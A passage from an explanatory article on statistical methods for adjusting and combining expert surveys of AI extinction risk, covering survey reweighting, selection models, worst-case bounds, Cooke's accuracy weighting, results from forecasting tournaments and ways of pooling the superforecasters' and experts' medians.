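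About 42% of the 80 experts in the XPT had attended an effective altruism meetup. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that attendees put AI extinction risk at 10% on average and the others put it at 2%. The raw mean would be 0.42 × 10 + 0.58 × 2 = 5.4%. If only 5% of the target population had attended a meetup, the weighted mean would be 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4%.

Each attendee gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.42, or 0.12, and each of the others gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.58, or 1.64. One person who had never been to a meetup therefore counts as much as about 14 people who had.

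### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, because the result depends mostly on the people with large weights. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size:

effective sample = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the meetup example, the 80 weights add up to 80 and their squares add up to about 125. The effective sample size is 80² / 125, or about 51 people, and the typical random error of the mean is about 25% larger than it would be for 80 equally weighted people.

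Kish's formula assumes that answers vary equally in every cell, which is doubtful for AI risk. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points for attendees' answers and 2 points for the others', the raw mean would have a typical error of about 0.9 points and the weighted mean only 0.3. Reweighting would then make the estimate more precise, because it gives less weight to the attendees, whose answers vary more.

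### Finding a weighted median

Most of the well-known estimates of AI risk are medians. To find a weighted median, the analyst sorts the answers from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order until reaching the answer that brings the running total to half of the total weight. This table shows the calculation for ten invented experts, four of whom had attended a meetup, again assuming that attendees make up 5% of the population.

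| Answer | Attended a meetup | Share of total weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | No | 15.8% | 31.7% |
| 1% | No | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| 2% | No | 15.8% | 63.3% |
| 3% | No | 15.8% | 79.2% |
| 5% | No | 15.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% | Yes | 1.25% | 96.3% |
| 7% | Yes | 1.25% | 97.5% |
| 8% | Yes | 1.25% | 98.8% |
| 20% | Yes | 1.25% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% at the fourth person, so the weighted median is 2%. The ordinary median is 4%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers.

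The weighted median would stay at 2% as long as attendees made up no more than 25% of the population, while the weighted mean would rise from 2% to 4% over that range. A median can therefore be less sensitive to a wrong guess about the population's makeup, although in a group this small it can jump when one person changes their answer.

### Raking

Post-stratification on several characteristics requires the population size of every combination, such as the number of women who work in industry. Analysts often know only the totals for each characteristic separately. Raking adjusts the weights to match the totals for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the weighted sample matches all the totals.

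Suppose a survey of 100 researchers has too many men and too many academics. The target population is 80% men and 60% academics.

| | Raw sample | After matching gender | After matching workplace | After matching gender again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in academia | 60 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 48.7 |
| Women in academia | 10 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Men in industry | 25 | 23.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Women in industry | 5 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

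The first adjustment multiplies every man's weight by 80/85 and every woman's by 20/15. Adjusting the weights to match the workplace totals then shifts the gender totals slightly, but after one more adjustment both the gender and workplace totals are correct to within a tenth of a person.

Raking does not correct the way characteristics are associated with each other in the sample. If women in industry were especially unlikely to answer, for a reason that did not apply to other women or to men in industry, the weighted totals for gender and sector could match the population's while the weight for women in industry was still wrong.

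### Inverse probability weighting

Inverse probability weighting starts from the people on the invitation list. The analyst fits a model that predicts, from recorded characteristics, the probability p that each person responds. Every respondent then gets a weight of 1/p:

estimate = Σ (y / p) / Σ (1 / p)

If 20% of junior academics and 8% of senior industry researchers respond, each junior academic who responds gets a weight of 5 and each senior industry researcher who responds gets 12.5, so that they also represent similar people who did not answer. When the only characteristic used is which cell a person belongs to, the result is the same as with post-stratification, but a model can also use characteristics such as age or citations without dividing them into bands.

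The method needs information about nonrespondents. The ESPAI team looked up the careers of 589 of them, so it could model who responded. The XPT had no list of invited experts, so nobody could do the same for its expert group. Everyone in the population must also have some chance of responding. A researcher who would never answer a survey about extinction has a response probability of zero, and reweighting other people's answers may not represent that researcher's opinion. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a respondent with a probability of 0.5% counts as 200 people. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate more stable.

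### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Narrowly defined cells make it more believable that respondents resemble the nonrespondents in their cell, but they leave few respondents in each, so the cell averages become unreliable. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) addresses this by estimating each cell's average with a statistical model that also uses responses from other cells.

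For a yes-or-no answer, the model has the form

log odds of yes = α + a(age) + a(sex) + a(state) + …

Each a is an adjustment for one category, such as people under 30. The model treats the adjustments for each characteristic as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its spread from the data. Estimates for categories with few respondents therefore stay close to the average unless the evidence is strong. The analyst then weights the estimated cell averages by cell size, as in ordinary post-stratification.

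Suppose a cell has two respondents whose mean estimate of the risk is 20%, while the rest of the model predicts 5%. If true cell averages typically differ from the prediction by 3 percentage points and individuals typically differ from their cell's average by 15, the model estimates the cell's average at about 6%. With 200 respondents and the same mean, it would estimate about 18%.

This method's best-known success used a very skewed sample. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues) analysed a poll that ran on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Anyone on the platform could take part, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney,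 but Barack Obama won the election.

Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left about two respondents per cell. One model estimated whether a person supported one of the two main candidates, and a second estimated whether that candidate was Barack Obama. They took the cell sizes from a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 voters, so they could have made the same forecast before the 2012 result.

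On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points from the result. In individual states, the median error was 1.8 points. Women aged 65 and over seldom play on an Xbox, but the method still put Obama's support among them at 49.5%, close to the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

The sample's size alone could not have corrected its bias. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would win easily, but he carried only two states. Wang and colleagues recount that the magazine had drawn mostly on its own subscribers and on owners of cars and telephones, few of whom supported Franklin Roosevelt.

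### Why elections are an easier case

The Xbox team knew how each respondent had voted in 2008, four years earlier. A past vote is a strong predictor of the next one, so people who voted the same way in 2008 and belong to the same party disagree much less, and it matters less which of them respond. Surveys of AI researchers lack a comparable variable. They record gender, region and citations, which are poor predictors of a person's view of extinction risk.

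This kind of information has mattered a lot in polling. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers for demographics, then for party as well. Adjusting for party showed that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates, and little from people changing their minds. Gelman, Goel and colleagues likewise found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people meant to vote.

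Gelman describes the mechanism as a feedback loop in which a candidate who is doing well has supporters who are more willing to answer polls, which exaggerates small changes in opinion. Something similar could happen in repeated surveys about AI. If alarming news makes worried researchers more willing to respond, the median risk estimate could rise between two rounds even though nobody had changed their estimate, and weighting by gender or region would not reveal this.

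Election analysts also have good figures for the population, because exit polls record the party, age and past vote of many voters. Pew Research Center could not find reliable figures for even the basic characteristics of AI researchers. Cerina and Duch note in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that recent successes of MRP with unrepresentative samples relied on high-quality data or large samples. But the XPT had only 29 forecasts of AI extinction risk from AI experts.

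Pollsters can check their reweighting against the election result and use past errors to correct the next poll. An election result is a count of opinions, so describing the population's opinions is nearly the same task as predicting the outcome. With AI risk these are different tasks, and reweighting only helps describe the population's opinions.

### What nobody knows about the population

The fall from 5.4% to 2.4% in the meetup example depends on the assumption that 5% of the target population had attended a meetup. Nobody knows the true share among AI experts, or among experts on the other risks in the XPT. The table shows the result for several assumptions, with the invented means of 10% and 2% unchanged.

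| Attendees' share of the population | Attendees' chance of joining compared with others' | Weighted mean | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 times | 2.4% | 51 |
| 14% | 4.4 times | 3.1% | 61 |
| 25% | 2.2 times | 4.0% | 72 |
| 42% | Equal | 5.4% | 80 |

The 14% comes from LEAP's initial list and is only a rough guide, because it counts ties to the movement rather than attendance at meetups. Using 14% instead of 5% makes the correction about a quarter smaller. Anyone who publishes a reweighted estimate should show a range like this one, because readers can't tell from a single figure that it depends on a guess that could be badly wrong.

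Even a precise population figure would not make the respondents in each cell representative. The bias that remains after post-stratification is the weighted average of the biases within the cells. Suppose that some experts who had never attended a meetup were worried and would say 11%, that the rest were unworried and would say 1%, and that the worried ones were twice as likely to join the sample. If the mean of those who joined were 2%, the mean for all non-attendees would be about 1.5%. Using that mean instead would lower the estimate for the whole population from 2.4% to about 1.9%, with the same correct share of attendees.

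### Removing knowledge along with bias

Reweighting makes the same adjustment whether people attend meetups because they are already worried about AI or they become worried by studying arguments they encounter there.

If the aim is to describe what experts believe, the reason attendees are worried doesn't matter. They are overrepresented in the sample either way, and reducing their weight brings the mean closer to the profession's. But the reason does matter if the aim is to estimate the risk accurately. If attendees are worried because they have seen more of the evidence, giving them less weight can make the estimate less accurate, just as a hospital would judge a patient's illness less accurately if it discounted the doctors who had read the scan because most of its doctors had not.

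Suppose the arguments are sound and learning them accounts for half of the 8-point difference between attendees and others. If the others had learned them too, their mean would have risen from 2% to 6%. Attendees make up 5% of the population, so the mean if everyone knew the arguments would be 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.2%. The raw mean of 5.4% is much closer to this than the weighted mean of 2.4%. If attendees had picked up their worry from friends, without any good evidence, the weighted mean would be the better estimate.

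Statistical adjustment can't show which explanation is true, because both produce the same answers in the same sample. This problem affects any characteristic that studying the subject might change, including familiarity with technical terms, time spent on AI safety and how much a respondent has thought about the subject. It doesn't affect gender or country of birth, but these are poor predictors of the answer. The most useful characteristics for correcting for concern about AI are therefore mostly those that knowledge could have changed.

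### Reweighting in existing AI surveys

Neither the published analysis of the 2023 ESPAI nor AI Impacts' reanalysis reweights respondents for their concern about AI risk. The published analysis, by Grace and colleagues, doesn't describe any weighting of respondents.

AI Impacts announced the reanalysis in December 2024. It draws on *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which covers only the questions about when AI will reach various abilities, not those about good and bad outcomes. The paper uses one kind of weighting. More people had forecast when machines could do every task than when they could do every occupation, so Adamczewski resampled the answers about occupations until the two sets counted equally. This change, along with using medians instead of means and fitting curves differently, put the date for a 50% chance of full automation at 2073.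 The original analysis had given 2047 for tasks alone.

That weighting counts the two questions equally. The survey software had assigned the questions at random, so weighting them equally can't correct for who chose to respond.

LEAP came closest to correcting for concern when it reweighted people with ties to effective altruism. This hardly changed its aggregate forecasts, but those were mostly about AI's progress and adoption. For the ESPAI, AI Impacts found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of AI. This is a rough check, since counting only those respondents is the most extreme way to weight against people with a strong interest in the subject.

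Ordinary demographic weights would barely change the ESPAI results. Highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, but 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. If, for illustration, these researchers were 20% of the sample, correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall share from 57.8% to 57.9%.

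Years of experience could matter more. Only 48% of respondents with at least 20 years in their field gave 5% or more, so a survey meant to represent only them would have a median below 5%. Focusing on this group changes the target population rather than correcting for nonresponse, and analysts should choose the population before seeing which choice gives the result they prefer.

Whether someone has signed a public statement about AI risk may be a better variable for weighting than gender or citations, because signing is much closer to the opinion in question. In 2023 many researchers signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A survey team could check who on its invitation list had signed, including people who never replied, and compare the response rates of signatories and others. This would require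 no new answers, but it would miss a lot of selection, because most people on the list would not have signed and many who agreed with the statement may never have seen it.

### Modelling selection on the answer itself

All of these weights fail if a person's estimate of the risk affects whether they respond, even among people with the same recorded characteristics. James Heckman's method, which researchers have applied to surveys of professors, tries to estimate that effect. In its simplest form it has two equations:

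a person responds if t + u > 0

answer = μ + e

Here t measures how strongly the survey encourages people to respond, u stands for a person's own willingness, and μ is the population mean that the analyst wants to know. The term e is the difference between the person's answer and that mean. If u and e are correlated, people who are more willing to respond also tend to give higher or lower answers. When both follow a normal distribution and u has a standard deviation of 1, the mean answer among respondents is

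μ + c × λ

The number c is the correlation between u and e, multiplied by the standard deviation of the answers. λ depends only on the response rate. It is about 1.75 when 10% of people respond, about 1.40 when 20% do, and falls to zero when everyone does.

The equation has two unknowns, μ and c, so a single response rate can't identify them. Identifying them requires something that changes the response rate without directly affecting the answers. A randomised payment is a good candidate.

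Imagine that a low payment brings in 10% of people, whose mean estimate is 9%, and a high payment brings in 20%, whose mean is 8%. Then

9 = μ + 1.75c

8 = μ + 1.40c

With unrounded values of λ, c is about 2.8 and μ is about 4.1%. The population mean would be about half of what either group of respondents said.

The result depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, because 80% of the population never responded and the data fit two other assumptions equally well. If the respondents' mean kept falling by one percentage point for each additional 10% of the population that responded, it would reach zero once everyone had. If all the nonrespondents resembled the people who responded only for the extra money, whose mean was 7%, the population mean would be 7.2%.

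The calculation also magnifies random error. With 10,000 people invited at each payment and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.1% would run from below zero to about 9%. Estimates of AI risk also aren't normally distributed, since most are low and a few are very high. Analysts can reduce this problem by modelling whether each answer exceeds a threshold such as 5%.

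Some analysts use Heckman's method without a variable such as a random payment. The method can still produce an estimate, but only the assumed shape of the distributions supports it. Nobody knows what the nonrespondents think about AI risk, so such an estimate deserves little trust.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that begins with no assumptions about nonrespondents and adds them one at a time. If a share f of the population responds and a share R of the respondents give some answer, the share of the whole population who would give it lies between

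f × R and f × R + (1 − f)

The lower figure assumes that no nonrespondent would give the answer, and the upper figure assumes that they all would. For the 2023 ESPAI, the share who would assign at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes is between about 9% and 94%. The median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the nonrespondents are a majority. The same is true of every survey with a response rate below one half, which includes nearly all surveys of AI experts.

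Assumptions about the nonrespondents narrow the range. If the ESPAI nonrespondents are on average no more worried than the respondents, whose mean was 9%, the population mean lies between 1.4% and 9%. If the nonrespondents' mean is also at least half the respondents', the range narrows to between 5.2% and 9%. Readers can see the effect of each assumption and reject any they find implausible. For example, someone who thinks that industry researchers, who responded less often, might be more worried than the rest would not accept the upper limit of 9%.

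### How strong selection would have to be

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strongly opinion would have to affect participation to overturn a conclusion, rather than estimating how strongly it did. Readers then judge whether the effect could have been that strong. One example is the break-even calculation for the ESPAI, in which a 1.4-fold difference in response rates was enough to bring the median below 5%.

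We can use the same reasoning to test whether selection alone could explain the gap in the XPT between the AI experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Grace and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for these medians: 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The intervals overlap slightly, so the gap is less certain than it seemed from the narrower intervals for extinction from all causes.

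For 29 answers, the lower end of such an interval lies near the ninth-lowest answer. About 9 of the AI experts therefore gave roughly 0.5% or less, and about 20 gave more. If experts in the higher group were 2.2 times (20/9) as likely to join the tournament as those in the lower group, the two groups would be equally common among all AI experts, and the median for the field would be about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' figure.

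Whether selection was that strong depends partly on the share of AI experts who had attended a meetup, which is unknown. Suppose that 42% of the AI experts in the tournament had attended one, as in the expert group as a whole, but only 5% of AI experts in general had. Attendees would then have been 14 times as likely to join the tournament as other AI experts. If all attendees put the risk above 0.5%, they would make up 10% of the more worried half of the field. That half would then have been 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.3, times as likely to join as the other half, which is just enough to remove the gap.

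If 14% of AI experts had attended, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.0, which is not quite enough. Both calculations assume that no attendee gave a low estimate, so the results are close to the largest effect that selection through meetups could have had. Other kinds of selection could have added to this effect or offset it. Counting meetup attendees in a random sample of AI researchers would narrow the range of plausible answers and cost far less than another tournament.

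## Weighting by accuracy and combining groups that disagree

Reweighting a sample helps describe what a population believes. Someone who mainly wants an accurate estimate of AI extinction risk might prefer accuracy weighting, which gives more weight to forecasters who did better on questions with known answers. This method has improved forecasts in several fields, but it has hardly changed estimates of AI risk so far, because forecasters with better records don't hold noticeably different views about the long run.

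### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a widely used form of accuracy weighting. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets, where people often have to make decisions before the outcome is known.

Each expert answers the questions the analyst cares about, plus calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For example, in a food poisoning study described in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

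Experts give three values for each question. They should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, 50% of being below the middle one and 95% of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into these bins, respectively.

The calibration score measures how closely the actual shares match the expected ones. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula:

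T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of calibration questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, and p is the expected share. The sum runs over the four bins. T is zero when s equals p in every bin and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

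An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges:

information = Σ p × ln(p / r)

Here r is the share of the plausible range that each bin covers. This range extends slightly beyond the true answer and all the experts' values. The analyst averages the result over all questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score. This table shows three invented experts who answered ten questions.

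| Expert | True answers in the four bins | T | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 78% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 21.5% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.5% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them, so C has almost no influence. Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than information does, because it varies so much between experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that the best expert's calibration score in a study was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

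Analysts usually also give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

### Whether the classical model beats equal weights

In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that the classical model beat equal weights in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens judged the forecasts by calibration multiplied by information, the same formula that sets the weights. This may have favoured the model. They also set and tested the weights on the same questions.

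In later work, analysts set the weights with about 80% of the calibration questions, tested the combined forecast on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Colson and Cooke found that the classical model beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally likely to win each study, the classical model would win at least 42 of 49 about once in five million tries.

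These tests still measured success with the model's own formula. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54, but they won because their ranges were narrower. Someone deciding how to prepare for a catastrophe might prefer the better calibrated forecast, even if its range is wider. But Colson and Cooke also cite a test that did not use the formula. In 74% of held-out predictions, the true answer was closer to the weighted forecast's median than to the equally weighted one's.

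Accuracy weighting can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. To test whether they are, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were just luck, the real panel's average calibration would be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20. The differences were therefore mostly real, although the team estimated that about a fifth of the panels might have had no real differences.

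### Weighting in geopolitical tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, used a simpler kind of weighting. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea. The 535 participants traded in a prediction market and had to state a probability before each trade. The researchers then combined these probabilities in several steps and compared the results with the market price.

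| Method | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Using only the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| Also weighting by past record | 0.217 |
| Also moving the result away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

The error score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. The researchers weighted each person by rating their past accuracy from 0.1 to 1 and raising that number to the fourth power. Someone with a 1 counted 16 times as much as someone with a 0.5, and 10,000 times as much as someone with a 0.1. They chose the fourth power because it had worked best in earlier years. An earlier study, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, also found that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of people's forecasts, but less accurate than weighted and adjusted forecasts from teams.

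Choosing the right forecasters can matter more than weighting their answers. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared 139 superforecasters with 430 other forecasters on 136 questions. The simple mean of the superforecasters' answers had a 15% lower error score than the best weighted combination of the others' answers. The XPT's organisers had already made such a choice by inviting superforecasters, so weighting by accuracy may add less within that group.

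The last step in the table, called extremising, uses the formula

new p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only some of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. If several people independently find different reasons to expect an event, their combined evidence supports a higher probability than their average forecast.

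### What the resolved XPT questions show

The XPT is the most direct test of accuracy weighting for AI risk, because the same people forecast both short-run events and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over the first 38 questions to resolve, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Weighting the two main groups by their overall accuracy would therefore give them nearly equal weight.

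The experts did better on four questions about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
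| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did better on some questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate on these climate questions.

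A reader might reasonably count only the AI questions, and the four results seem to favour the experts heavily. The MATH result was 2.3 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', and the ratios for the other three were 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Their product is about 65, so someone who began by trusting the two groups equally would end up giving the experts 98% of the weight.

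Multiplying the ratios assumes that the four results are independent, which is doubtful because someone who underestimated how quickly AI models would improve would probably be wrong on all four. If they count as a single result with a typical ratio of about 2.8, the experts get 74% of the weight. Calleo shows that dependence between questions is a general problem for the classical model, and estimates that the 18 to 21 calibration questions in each of three social science studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

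Being better at forecasting benchmarks may not make someone better at forecasting extinction. The XPT groups disagreed more about AI's effects on the world than about how quickly AI would improve, and benchmark results are evidence only about the latter.

### Why the weights hardly change the estimate

Accuracy weights can also apply to individuals, whatever group they belong to. They change the mean forecast only if accurate people have different views from inaccurate ones:

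weighted mean − simple mean = r × (SD of weights / mean weight) × SD of forecasts

Here r is the correlation between people's weights and their forecasts, and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose the weights vary a lot, with an SD equal to their mean, and the risk forecasts have an SD of 5 percentage points. If r is 0.05, weighting raises the mean forecast by 0.25 percentage points. If r is zero, weighting doesn't change the mean, even if some people are much more accurate than others.

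The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no such correlation in the XPT. In a group of 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a weak relationship could still exist. With the same invented figures, a correlation of 0.15 would change the mean by 0.75 points.

The accuracy scores are also uncertain. *The forecasting proficiency test*, from Telling the Future, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 different questions to reliably distinguish skill from luck. With only 38 questions, some closely related, luck affects the scores considerably and would hide part of any real relationship between skill and views on AI risk.

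Even careful studies can produce unstable weights when they have few calibration questions. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% across the sets.

Combining the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between them. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

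### Results that arrived later

More recent results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that this meant solving five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

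LEAP also covered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Only one had been solved when the panel made its forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2040. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six.

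One outcome isn't enough to tell which experts are reliable. A quarter of the panel had given this one a probability above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. Someone who said 81% gave it 2.7 times the probability that someone who said 30% did. A reader who had trusted two such forecasters equally could now justify giving 73% of the weight to the first. It would take about five independent results like this to raise the ratio of their weights to 100 to 1.

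The proof came much earlier than the 60% figure might suggest. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply less than 10% by November 2026. Some experts who gave 60% may have expected a proof soon and others one in the late 2030s, but we can't tell which from their forecasts for 2040.

Early results are also a biased sample of all results. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve before then only if it happens. Forecasters who gave low probabilities can't be proved right until the deadline. If a panel answered 20 such questions and three resolved early, all three would favour the people who expected fast progress, even if the other 17 events never happened. To avoid this bias, analysts can wait until every question in a set reaches its deadline, or ask about shorter periods.

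The next set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and one of them shows how uneven the evidence can be. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, so they would gain very little from being right.

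### Scoring forecasts without waiting for outcomes

Nothing that happens before an extinction could show who had estimated its probability correctly, so researchers have looked for other ways to score forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, scoring by actual outcomes, or a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group.

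In a second study, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the estimates could not be scored for accuracy. Karger and colleagues judged that the resulting ranking of policies looked sensible in hindsight, but that judgment is weaker evidence than the experiment.

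The method can also reward people for agreeing on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who earn a prize only if they give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research the question carefully and answer 500 million, or all make no effort and answer zero. In either case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, and expect such research to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do the same.

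This solves the problem of laziness but not shared bias. If careful research in their community usually produces an estimate ten times too high, Bob and Charlie will earn the most by giving that estimate. Karger and colleagues recommend using people with strong track records, who should be less biased, but nobody has a relevant track record for AI extinction risk.

Private knowledge is another problem, because a forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language has no reason to use it if the people whose forecasts she is predicting haven't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for published articles but not for a laboratory's confidential test results, which outsiders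 have almost no chance of finding.

Weighting by reciprocal scores would change the XPT estimates a great deal, unlike weighting by accuracy. The medians for the best-scoring fifth of each group average 0.16%, about a tenth of the average for the full groups. But the scores measured how well people knew other participants' opinions, so they are a poor reason to lower the estimates that much.

A related method scores forecasters by comparing their answers with their peers' answers on many questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) proposes using such scores as weights when forecasters have no track record, and cites evidence that they correlate with accuracy. The scores should be good at identifying careless forecasters in a mostly sensible group, but if eight out of ten forecasters share a mistaken assumption, the two who reject it may look careless.

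The "surprisingly popular" method is meant to find cases where an informed minority is right. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) explains, people give their own answer and predict what share of the group will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more common than the group predicted. This can work because people who know a surprising fact often know that most others are unaware of it. They predict little support for the right answer, which then proves more popular than predicted.

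Suppose 30 of 100 forecasters think AI extinction risk is above 1%, and the other 70 think it is below 1%. The 70 predict that 20% of the group will say "above 1%". If the 30 predict 40%, the average prediction is 26%. The actual share is 30%, which is higher than predicted, so the method chooses "above 1%". If the 30 instead predict 60%, the average prediction is 32%. The actual share is now lower than predicted, so the method chooses "below 1%".

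The evidence about AI is the same in both cases, which differ only in how well the worried forecasters know other people's opinions. This matters because XPT participants who strongly believed in AI risk tended to overestimate how worried others were. The method would penalize them for that error, although it might only reflect spending most of their time with people who agree with them.

### Combining 0.38% and 3%

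If no method can identify the better group, a reader may want to combine the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% with the AI experts' 3%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is

(0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), which gives 0.00381 for the superforecasters and 0.0309 for the experts. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

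√(0.00381 × 0.0309) = 0.0109

Converting back to a probability gives 0.0109 / 1.0109, or about 1.07%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the reader thinks one group has the right probability but doesn't know which. There is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.38% and a 50% chance that it is 3%, so the overall risk is 1.69%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same number, and each estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

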